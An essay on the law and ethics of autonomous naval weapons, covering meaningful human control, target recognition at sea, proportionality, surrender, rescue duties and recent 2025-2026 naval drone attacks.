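In "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs" (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke question the assumption, common in debates about supervision, that people will direct the machines. Military writers often describe a future team of humans and machines as a centaur, with a human head in command of a powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more teams to resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Computers may become good at planning and allocating tasks before robots can match people's physical skills, and commanders may then let software direct people's movements and select their targets.

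On a warship, the software might choose the course, assign the targets and recommend when to fire, while sailors load the weapons and press the button. A human would be in the loop for every shot, but he would have little real control if he had to explain himself whenever he refused a recommendation but not when he accepted one. He would be like Sparrow's fighter pilot, except that the software would choose his missions as well as label his targets.

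Most definitions of autonomous weapons would not cover such a ship, because a person fires each weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system and changing the American definition to match. The proposal fits the Gettysburg well. No single device on that ship was an autonomous weapon, but the captain's decision depended on a chain of sensors, data links and labels that he could not inspect in the time he had.

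### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 made popular from 2013. States have never agreed on a definition, but the phrase roughly means that a person has enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to count as that person's decision. The word "meaningful" excludes Asaro's button-presser, who has only formal control.

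In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it. The "tracing" condition requires that its actions lead back to at least one human who understands what the system can do and accepts their moral role in its use.

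Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. If the patrol submarine held its fire whenever a decent captain would, and the officer fully understood what it could and couldn't do, the patrol might satisfy both. Asaro would still forbid it. So people who agree on the phrase can disagree about the patrol, which may be part of the reason the phrase is popular.

The Department of Defense's directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level suits every weapon and situation. It also said that people can exercise judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

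The difference between judgement and control matters for the patrol case. Control suggests that someone can still affect what happens, and by day 19 the officer cannot. Judgement may be complete at launch, as Schmitt and Thurnher argue, and the department could decide that judgement at launch is the appropriate level for a submarine that has to stay silent. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to a description quoted in Breaking Defense.

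The directive does place a duty on the officer herself. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This is the American answer to Sparrow's question about who is responsible. If the submarine sinks a hospital ship, investigators will ask whether she took proper care at launch. If she did, they may decide that nobody was at fault, as investigators did after the Vincennes.

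In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. A presidential order of 5 June 2026 required an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security complained that people routinely confuse the categories of autonomous weapon and called the revision a chance to tighten them.

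A revision could also define "appropriate" more precisely by stating how many vessels one person may supervise, how long that person must have for each decision, and what information they need besides the machine's conclusion. Such rules would have addressed much of what went wrong on the Gettysburg, and they would suit armed surface boats that stay in contact. They would not help with the patrol submarine, whose officer can take as long as she wants to decide before it sails but has no chance to decide afterwards.

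## Choosing lawful targets at sea

Once the patrol submarine has sailed, its software has to pick out lawful targets without help. Sparrow and Lucas expect distinction to be easier for machines at sea than elsewhere, but they describe cases in which a machine could easily attack the wrong ship. They also think that weighing the harm of an attack is harder for a machine than finding the right target.

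### Why ships are easier to sort than people

Lawful targets are easier to identify at sea than on land, where a soldier may have to work out whether a man with a rifle is an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. Sparrow and Lucas write that wartime vessels divide more or less naturally into those that take part in the fighting and those that do not. There are also fewer ships to tell apart, and there are hardly any civilian submarines.

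A ship's engines, shafts and propeller blades also produce steady tones, from which sonar analysts can work out how many shafts it has and how fast it is going, as Tyagi (2026) explains in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*. A warship may legally fly a false flag in wartime, which could fool a human lookout. Sparrow and Lucas expect an autonomous vessel to rely instead on sound or the ship's radar outline, which are harder to disguise.

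### Warships of the wrong navy

An attacker that has identified a contact as a warship still has to determine whether it is an enemy. The ship's design may not be enough, because shipyards sell the same design to several countries. Greece and Turkey both operate frigates of the German MEKO 200 type, for example, and a navy at war with only one of them would have no right to sink the other's ships. In such cases, Sparrow and Lucas think an attacker has to consider where the ship has been and whether it is behaving like a threat. In 2016 they considered it an open question whether computers would ever do this well enough.

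A navy could avoid the problem by programming its vessels to attack only ships that are already firing. Sparrow and Lucas note that this would make the vessels much less useful for strikes or for closing off an area. Under this rule, the patrol submarine could not have attacked a frigate that was merely passing by.

A correctly identified enemy warship can still be an unlawful target because of where it is. On 22 November 2026, Ukrainian naval drones attacked two Russian vessels in or off the Libyan port of Benghazi, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (2026). The warship Merkury sank. Schmitt and McLaughlin conclude in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port* (2026) that this attack violated the law of neutrality, and that an attack anywhere else in Libya's territorial sea would have too.

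Machines could follow this rule well. Engineers can draw the limits of neutral waters on a chart, as they can for the marine sanctuary in Lucas's example, and program a submarine not to fire inside them, provided it can determine its position. President Zelensky claimed responsibility for the Benghazi attack, so if Schmitt and McLaughlin are right, people chose to carry out an attack that such a program would have prevented. But the chart has to be up to date. If a country joined or left the war on day 10, a submarine that receives no messages would still be using the old list of neutral states on day 19.

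### Tankers for the army and tankers for export

Merchant ships are harder to classify because their status depends on what they are doing. The San Remo Manual, a statement of the law of naval war that experts completed in 1994, allows attacks on merchant ships that carry enemy troops or otherwise make "an effective contribution to military action". Navies used to check what a ship was doing by stopping and searching it, but Sparrow and Lucas doubt that an autonomous vessel could do either.

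In July 2026 Ukraine's military said that over two days its drones had hit a dozen tankers delivering fuel to occupied Crimea (MarineLink, *Ukraine Attacks a Dozen Russian Shadow Fleet Tankers Over Two Days*, 2026). Hans Boserup, in the blog post *Ukraine Asks the IMO to Treat Russia’s Tankers as Warships*, considers tankers like these lawful targets because the fuel goes to Russian forces. He thinks that tankers taking Russian crude to India or China mostly are not. Those tankers earn money for the war, but the San Remo experts considered making that a ground for attack and rejected the idea.

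The rule is also in dispute. The United States has long held the wider view that an object can become a target by sustaining the enemy's war economy. Boserup reports that the German scholar Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg thinks other states may be tacitly accepting Ukraine's strikes by staying silent, while Himanil Raina, a scholar in Geneva, replies that silence proves very little. Engineers who programmed a submarine to attack tankers would have to choose which interpretation of the rule to build in.

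Two tankers of the same design can sound alike even if one is supplying an army and the other a refinery in Asia. Most large ships broadcast their name, type and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but this may not help because crews can switch it off or send false data. A ship's claimed registration can also be unreliable. The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attacks on Three Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tankers in the Black Sea* (2026) describes three tankers that drones targeted on 28 May 2026. One claimed to be registered in Palau, but a shipping database listed its flag as unknown, and the same database listed another tanker's flag as false.

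A narrow enough order can remove some of the doubt about whether a ship is a lawful target. If intelligence officers have established that every tanker on a certain route to Crimea carries military fuel, a machine only has to recognise a tanker and check its position. But people have already done the interpretation, and the order is safe only while their conclusion remains true.

### How traffic changes the error rate

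In a hypothetical example, a navy has a classifier, a program that sorts contacts into types, which correctly identifies 99 per cent of enemy vessels and 99 per cent of all others. The navy lets its submarine attack anything the classifier flags as an enemy. On one patrol, the submarine detects 200 surface ships: 2 enemy warships and 198 merchant ships. On another, it detects 4 submerged contacts, 2 of which are enemy submarines.

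| | Surface patrol | Submerged patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vessels | 2 | 2 |
| Other vessels | 198 | 2 |
| Enemy vessels flagged, on average | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Other vessels flagged, on average | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Share of attacks on the wrong vessel | 50% | 1% |
| Share after a human check | 5% | About 0.05% |

The same program is wrong in half of its attacks on the surface and in one attack in 100 underwater, because a flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a contact is an enemy by 99, whatever the starting odds. A flag raises the odds from 2 to 198 to even on the surface, and from even to 99 to 1 underwater. To do as well on the surface as underwater, the classifier would have to misidentify about one merchant ship in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

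A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a weapon will make. A program that called all 200 surface ships merchant ships would also be right 99 per cent of the time but would never find a warship. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), which covers programs that identify ships in radar images, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when some types of ship are much rarer than others.

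The underwater result also rests on the generous assumption that the classifier can tell enemy submarines from others. Submerged contacts that are not enemies will mostly be friendly or neutral submarines, and some may belong to the same class as the enemy's. Russia, China, India and Iran, for example, all have Russian Kilo-class submarines. If the classifier cannot tell the two neutral submarines from the two enemy ones, half of its attacks will be wrong underwater as well. Because civilian submarines are scarce, these mistakes would mostly endanger the crews of neutral navies rather than civilians.

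Suppose that a person reviews each flagged contact, using a photograph or a report from another ship, and is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the classifier is. Over 100 surface patrols, the reviewer would stop about 188 attacks on merchant ships and about 10 on enemy warships. Over 100 submerged patrols, the reviewer would stop about 2 wrongful attacks and about 10 lawful ones. Sparing two neutral submarines may well be worth missing ten enemy ones, but the check prevents far more wrongful attacks in a busy shipping lane. It is also easier to arrange there, because contacting a person from a submarine gets harder with depth.

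### How well machines recognise ships

No public source gives the error rate of a navy's own classifier. The best open evidence comes from researchers who train programs on underwater recordings of civilian ships, and it is less encouraging than it once seemed. Tyagi notes that programs reached accuracies in the mid-90s on older tests. But many of those tests used recordings of the same ships for training and testing, so a program could do well by memorising individual ships.

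Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured how much accuracy is inflated when the same ship appears in both the training and the test recordings. In two well-known collections, the inflation was between 10 and 48 percentage points. They then built a larger collection from 4,218 vessels, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their best program sorted short recordings into tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise, and was right 66.5 per cent of the time for ships that were not in its training data. It often confused tankers with cargo ships.

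More data helps, but slowly. In the experiments, each doubling of the number of different ships added about 2.5 points. If that trend held, reaching 90 per cent would take nine or ten doublings, or well over a million ships, so most of the improvement would have to come from better methods.

Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) report similar results in *ONCship*. Their best program sorted ships into four civilian types with 69.4 per cent accuracy. Attempts to pick out an individual ship from 50 known ones succeeded about 53 per cent of the time. Tyagi set a stricter test, in which the program had to recognise a ship from its noise on a different occasion. Its first choice was right in only a quarter of cases. Combining it with a traditional method raised this to 35 per cent. He concludes that such programs can give a human analyst a shortlist but cannot identify a ship by themselves.

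The patrol submarine could be more or less accurate than these figures suggest. It can follow a contact for hours, whereas the programs had clips of a few seconds or a minute. Navies have better sonar than a single microphone on the seabed, and they keep secret libraries of recordings. Telling a frigate from a container ship may also be easier than telling a tanker from a cargo ship. But navies build warships to be quiet, and Hashemi and colleagues used only ships within two kilometres with no other ship nearby. The public data also include very few military vessels, which account for about 0.3 per cent of the labelled clips in the collection by Cao and colleagues.

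Cameras may do better on the surface. In 2026 the company SEA.AI announced that its cameras would go on military uncrewed boats made by the Florida firm MARTAC, where software would classify contacts without anyone reviewing the images. The announcement, carried in MarineLink's *MARTAC Integrates SEA.AI Maritime Machine Vision on USVs*, gives no accuracy figures. One of MARTAC's boats spent eight days at sea by itself in May 2026 and steered around real ships, but avoiding a ship does not require identifying whose it is.

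A weapon also needs a way to record that it cannot identify a contact. *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025) describes a collection of satellite images that sorts ships into 41 detailed types but keeps several "Other" categories, partly for ships that nobody could identify because the image was too coarse. A submarine could hold its fire whenever it placed a contact in such a category. Tyagi's program can likewise classify a ship as matching none it has encountered before, an option most classifiers lack.

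Supporters of these weapons sometimes take good target recognition for granted. Toscano, a US Navy lawyer, argues in *Friend of Humans* that autonomous weapons will obey the law of war more effectively than people, but he admits in a footnote that this assumes sensors and artificial intelligence that critics call impossible. Sparrow and Lucas expected recognition to be easier than reasoning. Since 2016, however, software has become far better at reasoning about a situation, while the public evidence that it can recognise ships by sound is still weak. A program that draws sensible conclusions from a ship's route and behaviour is now much easier to imagine, but it will still draw the wrong ones if the sonar software has misidentified the ship.

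### Weighing crews and oil against military advantage

Even if a ship is a lawful target, an attacker has to judge whether sinking it is worth the harm. Sparrow doubts that machines will be able to make this judgement in the foreseeable future. Lucas is more hopeful, but they agree that some of these judgements are simpler at sea. There are often no civilians at risk. Fewer units also take part in a battle than on land, so a computer could more plausibly estimate what sinking one of them would achieve.

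As combatants, enemy sailors are liable to attack for a military purpose, but their deaths still count morally, which makes the moral question harder than the legal one. If the frigate in the patrol case was on its way to be scrapped, killing 150 people to sink it would be very hard to justify. The number of deaths is also hard to predict. Sparrow and Lucas point out that an attacker often cannot know whether a weapon will sink a ship or only damage it, so the same torpedo might kill almost nobody or almost everyone.

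Merchant crews have a stronger claim to protection because they are civilians, and many are not from either country at war. After a Russian drone killed the master of a ship bound for Ukraine in September 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attack Kills Master, Injures Three Crewmembers in Black Sea* (2026) observed that shipping now relies heavily on seafarers from neutral countries. Some reportedly do not know the risks or are pressured to accept them, so an attacker cannot easily say that these crews chose to take part in the war.

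Damage to the sea matters partly because people depend on it for food and work, and they may go on suffering long after the war. Many people also think a coral reef is worth protecting for its own sake. Sparrow and Lucas think this damage is especially difficult to weigh, because wind and tides spread it, marine ecosystems are complicated, and people disagree about what the things at risk are worth.

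The tanker Altura shows how much the answer can vary for a single ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Europeans vow to get tougher on Russia's shadow fleet of oil tankers* (2026) describes how an uncrewed vessel hit it on 26 March 2026, about 14 nautical miles north of the Bosphorus, with 27 Turkish crew and reportedly 140,000 tonnes of crude oil aboard. None of the crew was hurt, but sinking the tanker could have polluted a long stretch of coast. When drones targeted the Altura again in May, it was empty, so sinking it would have spilled no cargo.

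A machine could deal with part of this. A loaded tanker sits lower in the water, which a camera can detect, and forecasters already use computers to predict where spilled oil will drift, a calculation a captain could not do in his head. Lucas's hope looks reasonable here, and Sparrow's pessimism about what computers can know is out of date. In 2026 a general-purpose language model can explain what a frigate contributes to a blockade, or why a spill near a strait is worse than one in mid-ocean. I know of no public test that would show whether it does so reliably enough to control a torpedo.

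Better reasoning does not supply missing facts, though. By day 19 the submarine has received no messages for weeks, so it has no information about whether the two governments are about to sign a ceasefire. More knowledge also cannot settle how much oil on a beach is acceptable in exchange for sinking one frigate. People have to decide that, and when they decide in advance they can do so only roughly, for example by forbidding attacks on loaded tankers within 50 miles of a coast.

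### Precautions for a vessel with no crew

The San Remo Manual requires attackers to take "all feasible measures to gather information" about whether the area contains anything that is not a military objective. What is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker. A submarine captain does not have to surface beside a possible enemy warship to get a better look, because there is a limit to the risk a crew can be expected to take for strangers.

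Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an uncrewed submarine may have a duty to take riskier precautions, such as surfacing or using active sonar, because it has no crew to protect. It might even have to wait for a person's approval to attack. That could be a reasonable extra precaution even if the machine were as reliable as people. Taken to its conclusion, this argument would make fully autonomous attacks wrong whenever it was possible to ask a person for approval.

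In the invented example, if a camera were also right 99 per cent of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the sonar's, requiring both to agree would cut the share of attacks on the surface that are wrong from one in two to about one in 100. The camera check would do better than the human check did, and it needs no radio link.

Sparrow and Lucas give two replies on the navy's behalf, one of which appeals to military necessity. The vessel is valuable even without a crew, and a precaution that would probably destroy it in the middle of a battle is not feasible in any useful sense. This argument has some force, since the law has never required attackers to sacrifice their weapons. But navies want uncrewed vessels largely because they can risk losing them. A navy that sends a submarine somewhere too dangerous for a crew because it is expendable cannot then treat its loss as unacceptable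 when risking it would protect a ferry.

The other reply is that people may depend on the vessel. If it is guarding a convoy, losing it could expose hundreds of sailors to attack, and their lives count as much as those of the people on an unidentified ship. This reply is strong for an escort and fairly weak for the patrol submarine, which works alone.

The risk of taking a precaution also depends on what the contact turns out to be. Active sonar would warn an enemy frigate, which could escape or attack, but a container ship cannot hunt a submarine. So unless an enemy is listening nearby, the precaution is least risky when the submarine is about to attack a civilian ship by mistake. The submarine cannot identify the kind of ship in advance, but the officer knows how crowded the area is. She could order it to take a second look at every target near a shipping lane and allow it to rely on sonar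 alone in empty water.

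## Surrender, rescue and navigation when the attacker is a machine

An attacker at sea has duties besides choosing a lawful target. A warship must hold its fire if the enemy surrenders, help people in the water after a battle, and leave the sea usable for ships not involved in the war. Captains have traditionally carried out these duties, but the patrol submarine has no captain. Sparrow and Lucas therefore ask whether an armed uncrewed craft is a vessel, with a vessel's duties, or a weapon, for which the person who launches it is responsible.

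### Vessel or weapon?

The rules of naval war mostly apply to ships rather than individual sailors, because a sailor can do little without the rest of the crew. In 2016 Sparrow and Lucas thought lawyers were starting to regard the larger autonomous craft as vessels too. A remotely piloted boat can count as an extension of the ship that controls it, but a craft that spends weeks alone is harder to see that way. If an autonomous craft is a weapon rather than a vessel, it has no duties of its own, and the officer who launches it must make sure its use is lawful.

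Lawyers also ask whether such a craft can be a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A navy could argue that people ashore meet both conditions. But according to *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017), uncrewed craft are unlikely to qualify as warships, and it is unclear whether they are even ships.

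Whether an uncrewed craft counts as a warship matters because only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking enemy ships. According to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, many of the experts revising the San Remo Manual opposed counting certain uncrewed craft as warships, a position that would bar those craft from carrying out attacks. A navy could try to avoid that result by treating the craft as a means of warfare, an alternative that *From technology to law* examines. The craft would then be like a missile, which has no belligerent rights itself but is fired by a warship that does.

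The San Remo Manual was written without uncrewed warships in mind, as Defense One (2023) pointed out. Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues address uncrewed craft in *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), which is meant to state the law as it is, not as it should be. The second edition, published in 2025, made no major changes, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025). Neither manual is a treaty, so neither can settle the question for states that disagree.

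For moral purposes, whether we call a craft a vessel should depend on what it does. A torpedo destroys itself when it hits its target, whereas the patrol submarine fires and then sails on to look for another ship, much as a crewed submarine would. But a machine can't have duties in the way a captain does. Calling the submarine a vessel can only mean that its designers must make it able to do what a vessel has to do, and that a navy must not send it out unless they have.

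### Recognising surrender

People surrender to save their lives, and the enemy has reason to accept, because a crew that expects no mercy will fight on and kill more of the enemy's people. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The law also prohibits denial of quarter, which Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes as fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors.

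Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why surrender may be hard for machines to recognise. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to put himself in the enemy's power, and to signal this clearly enough that an enemy who ignored the signal would be negligent. People infer these intentions from the situation, and they have to watch for feigned surrender, a form of what lawyers call perfidy. An autonomous weapon that spared every ship with a white flag would be easy to fool, because a crew could raise the flag when the weapon approached and start fighting again once it had gone.

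A machine probably cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that even a crew that surrenders in good faith may rejoin the war after a reasonable time if nobody comes to collect them. The machine's owners might therefore come to treat every surrender to it as a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

Sparrow expects the problem to be easier at sea than in a city. Warships signal surrender with flags and lights, which machines can already recognise fairly well, and a submarine can surface and send its crew on deck. However, a submerged attacker finds its targets mainly by sound, which cannot reveal a white flag. The patrol submarine might hear that the frigate had stopped its engines, but frigates also do that to listen for submarines. To see a flag, it would have to put a camera above the surface, where the frigate might detect it.

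### How long a weapon may roam

A heavy torpedo fired at maximum range can take up to 40 minutes to reach its target. Sparrow and Lucas consider it a tragedy but not a crime if the target surrenders during that time and is destroyed anyway, whereas a ship that fires on an enemy who has clearly surrendered commits a war crime.

Suppose the frigate in the patrol case had surrendered to another ship on day 18, and the submarine sank it on day 19 anyway. If the submarine is a weapon, the officer is like someone whose torpedo was already in the water, and the sinking is a tragedy. If the submarine is a vessel, the sinking is a crime, but it is hard to say who committed it, because the machine cannot be a criminal and the officer did not know that the frigate had surrendered.

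Sparrow and Lucas doubt that the comparison with a torpedo still works if days pass between launch and attack. In his 2015 paper, Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that the person launching it can observe, so that person can check that none of them has surrendered. A weapon on a "long leash" roams for a long time or has a wide choice of targets. His main example is an autonomous submarine ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area, which is almost exactly the patrol case.

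The length of a deployment alone cannot distinguish weapons from vessels, because a moored mine may stay in place for years and still be a weapon. Sparrow adds that the risk of hitting a surrendered ship does not grow steadily with time, since captors usually take such ships out of the area. A better test is how long the officer's knowledge of the likely targets remains good enough to justify an attack. That might be an hour during a battle or several days in a quiet stretch of ocean.

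The risk also depends on how often the machine misses a surrender. If the submarine has a 2 per cent chance of meeting a surrendered ship during its patrol, and it misses half of all surrenders, the chance that it will attack a surrendered ship is 1 per cent. Some people would accept that risk if a human captain would have done no better.

Sparrow suggests that low risk may not be enough, because the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake. If an attack relies on a calculation made before launch, nobody has checked whether the people on that particular ship have surrendered. This argument is close to Asaro's demand for a human judgement about every attack, and someone who rejects that demand will probably reject this argument too.

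Sparrow's other objection is that letting a weapon operate with little human supervision may deny quarter. An officer who uses a weapon she knows cannot recognise surrender leaves some crews with no way to surrender to it, although she doesn't intend this. Whether she breaks the rule against denying quarter depends on whether it requires her to keep surrender possible or only forbids her to rule it out deliberately. The custom of war gives some support to the second, narrower reading, since attackers do not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking. But a crew that has already raised a white flag has a stronger claim to be spared than one that has not. On the narrower reading, a navy could escape that claim by building a weapon that cannot see flags, which seems wrong.

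Sparrow also considers whether launching a weapon counts as attacking every ship it might strike. If so, the officer attacks a surrendered ship whenever any enemy ship in the area surrenders, even if the submarine recognises the surrender and holds its fire. With 20 enemy ships in the area, each with a 1 per cent chance of surrendering during the patrol, this would happen on about 18 per cent of patrols. He remarks that the officer would then need a responsibility gap to protect her from blame. It is more sensible to reject that assumption about launching, because the officer puts all 20 ships at risk but attacks only those the submarine fires on.

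In modern war, a single warship rarely surrenders in the middle of a patrol. A greater danger is that a whole navy stops fighting while an autonomous submarine is out of contact, and the submarine may keep attacking. Crewed submarines have killed people this way too. Germany ordered its submarines to cease fire in early May 1945, but on 7 May U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland. Its captain said he had not received the order.

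A navy could reduce this danger by having its submarine listen for a recall at set times, since receiving a message reveals much less than sending one. The officer in the patrol case sent hers out with no means of recall for 30 days. The frigate had not surrendered, so sinking it broke no rule about surrender. If it had surrendered, the comparison with a torpedo would be a poor excuse, because the officer chose such a long delay.

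### Surrender beacons and disabled ships

Sparrow considers, as one solution, equipping armed forces with electronic beacons that would send an agreed surrender signal to any autonomous weapon nearby. Ships could carry them easily, though most insurgents could not. But weapons would still need to recognise flags and gestures unless the beacon became the only way to surrender to a machine, and in that case a crew whose beacon had been destroyed could not surrender. Sparrow leaves open whether that would be acceptable.

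Requiring ships to carry beacons seems unfair, because the navy that builds the machine creates the need for them, while its enemies would have to buy them to keep a protection they already have. Beacons would still be useful alongside flags and lights, and Sparrow notes that they could protect ships that have become hospital ships. To warn a submerged submarine, a beacon would have to make a sound, since radio waves barely penetrate seawater. A dishonest captain who suspected a submarine was near could also switch on his beacon for an hour and then resume fighting.

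Some crews cannot signal surrender because their ship is listing too badly. Sparrow and Lucas think it is morally wrong, even if legal, to attack a warship too damaged to be a threat, because killing its crew would achieve too little. A person can sometimes recognise that a ship is in this condition from general knowledge of ships and of how people behave in trouble, but software may mistake a drifting wreck for a frigate lying in wait.

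A cautious rule would avoid many of these mistakes. If the submarine's torpedo had crippled the frigate without sinking it, the submarine could hold its fire unless the frigate got under way again or used its weapons. Waiting would endanger the submarine, but it carries no crew. Navies have often finished off crippled ships to stop the enemy from towing them home for repairs, but the submarine could wait to do so until the frigate's crew had left.

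### The duty to rescue

Seafarers expect others to rescue them if they are shipwrecked, whatever their nationality. Sparrow and Lucas compare the custom to insurance, because anyone who goes to sea may one day need help, and everyone is safer if everyone is expected to give it. The custom survives in war because an enemy sailor in the water is hors de combat (out of the fight), and the sea will probably kill him if nobody picks him up.

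Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 turns the custom into law. After each engagement, the warring parties must take "all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick" and to search for the dead. The duty begins when the local fighting stops or pauses, so a captain need not lower boats while other enemy ships are shooting at him. Because the duty binds each side as a whole, another ship or aircraft may do the rescuing.

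In *Naval robots and rescue*, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017) worry that the duty to take "all possible measures" to rescue people may require nothing if the only craft close enough to help is uncrewed and has no means of helping. They argue that designers should give larger uncrewed craft some ability to assist a rescue.

Defenders of the duty to rescue survivors at sea give several reasons for it. It greatly benefits people in the water, while most ships will rarely have to carry it out. Once a ship has sunk, the deaths of its survivors do little to win the war. Families need to know what happened to their relatives and to bury them if they can. Even a small chance of rescue gives people hope, and it is cruel to leave them without any. Sailors are also enemies only because their states are at war, and helping them acknowledges this.

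A crewed ship may refuse to attempt a rescue that would seriously endanger its own people. This excuse is much weaker for an uncrewed craft, which has nobody aboard, and Sparrow and colleagues conclude that such a craft may have to do more to rescue people than a crewed ship. Sailors elsewhere sometimes rely on the craft, and a navy can give this as a reason not to risk it, but that doesn't show that the craft should never help.

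Another reply is that a craft without the means to rescue has no duty to do so. Torpedoes, mines and cruise missiles sink ships without helping the survivors, and hardly anyone has objected. Sparrow and colleagues answer that torpedoes and mines blow up when they attack, whereas many uncrewed craft will still be there afterwards. Engineers also could not have built a torpedo that rescued people, so nobody had reason to ask for one. They add that the engineers who decide what a craft can do have little reason to fear ending up in the water themselves.

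A strike aircraft cannot pick up survivors, but its crew can report them to nearby ships, and Sparrow and colleagues think the crew has a moral duty to do so. If people accept aircraft that can only report survivors, they should probably also accept uncrewed craft that can only report them. An uncrewed craft that cannot even report survivors is harder to defend.

### The Laconia and the Caribbean

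In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner Laconia off West Africa. Its captain, Werner Hartenstein, learned that the liner had been carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners, along with British soldiers and civilians. He began picking up survivors, radioed uncoded calls for help and displayed a Red Cross flag. An American bomber attacked the submarine anyway, while it had survivors aboard and was towing lifeboats. Admiral Karl Dönitz then ordered German submarines to stop rescuing people.

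At the Nuremberg trials, as Sparrow and colleagues recount, Germany argued that a submarine's safety came before rescue, and that submarines had too little space and too few crew to help. The judges rejected this excuse in the case of merchant ships. A 1936 protocol normally required a submarine to make sure the people aboard a merchant ship were safe before sinking it, and the judges held that a captain who could not do so had to let the ship go. However, they did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare.

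An uncrewed submarine that cannot make a merchant ship's crew safe may not sink the ship while it keeps its protection, even if the submarine was built without the means to rescue anyone. Warships are different, because a submarine may sink them without first helping the crew. After the British submarine Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, it left the area, and other ships rescued more than 700 people over the next two days.

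People have also killed survivors, not only left them behind. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that President Trump said was carrying drugs, and 11 people died. The Washington Post reported in November that a second strike had killed two men who survived the first. The White House confirmed the second strike in December and said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered it lawfully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied the newspaper's report that he had ordered the killing of everyone aboard. Members of Congress who watched video of the attack disagreed about whether the survivors were helpless.

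Many lawyers deny that the United States was in an armed conflict with the people on the boat. If they are right, the law of war did not permit anyone to kill them. Even if there was an armed conflict, the survivors were protected unless they were still fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. Human control did not protect the two survivors. A machine that attacked only ships might not have fired on them, but it would not have rescued them either.

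A human attacker can choose to rescue survivors, as Hartenstein began to do without orders. A submarine programmed only to find and sink ships would have sailed on. But his superiors stopped later rescues with a single order. If engineers had built life rafts and a distress signal into every submarine, an admiral could presumably have had those disabled too.

### What the patrol submarine could have carried

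Sparrow and colleagues describe three levels of help that designers could build into a craft. The simplest is to detect possible survivors and report where they are. A craft could also release life rafts, perhaps while submerged. The most ambitious design would take people aboard, but only a very large craft could do this. The navy would have to stop the survivors from seizing or sabotaging it, and the survivors would have to care for their own wounded. Sparrow and colleagues thought in 2017 that this was not yet technically feasible.

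The usual objection to the first two levels is that they would reveal the submarine's position. Sparrow and colleagues mention that navies already have devices that a submarine can leave behind to transmit after it has gone. If the patrol submarine released such a buoy and moved away at 6 knots, an hour later it could be anywhere in an area of more than 100 square nautical miles. The explosion of the frigate may also have already alerted the enemy that a submarine is nearby. An hour is a long time for survivors to spend in cold water, so the submarine should release rafts immediately and delay only the signal.

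The submarine could also endanger the rescuers. In September 1914 the German submarine U-9 torpedoed the British cruiser Aboukir, then sank two more cruisers that had stopped to help. The Second Geneva Convention protects hospital ships and coastal rescue craft (discussed in *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, 2016), but a warship does not gain that protection by picking up survivors. A submarine with orders to sink enemy warships would probably fire on the next frigate to arrive. A navy could program it not to attack near the last ship it sank for a day or so. The enemy might exploit this pause, but only after losing a ship.

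On day 19 the patrol submarine released nothing, and the officer did not know there was anyone to rescue. If the submarine was a vessel, it failed to meet a vessel's duty to rescue because the navy sent it to sea with no means of helping. If it was a weapon, it had no such duty, but Article 18 still bound the navy. The navy could not rescue people it did not know about, but a cheap buoy could have alerted it. Whether the submarine counts as a vessel or a weapon therefore matters less for rescue than for surrender.

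### Drifting mines and freedom of navigation

The high seas are open to everyone, provided that each ship respects the others' freedom to use them, which at a minimum means avoiding collisions. The international collision rules require a lookout "by sight and hearing", which suggests a person, but Sparrow and Lucas see no reason why a machine that avoids collisions as well as a person does should not satisfy them. Armed craft could also attack a neutral ship by mistake.

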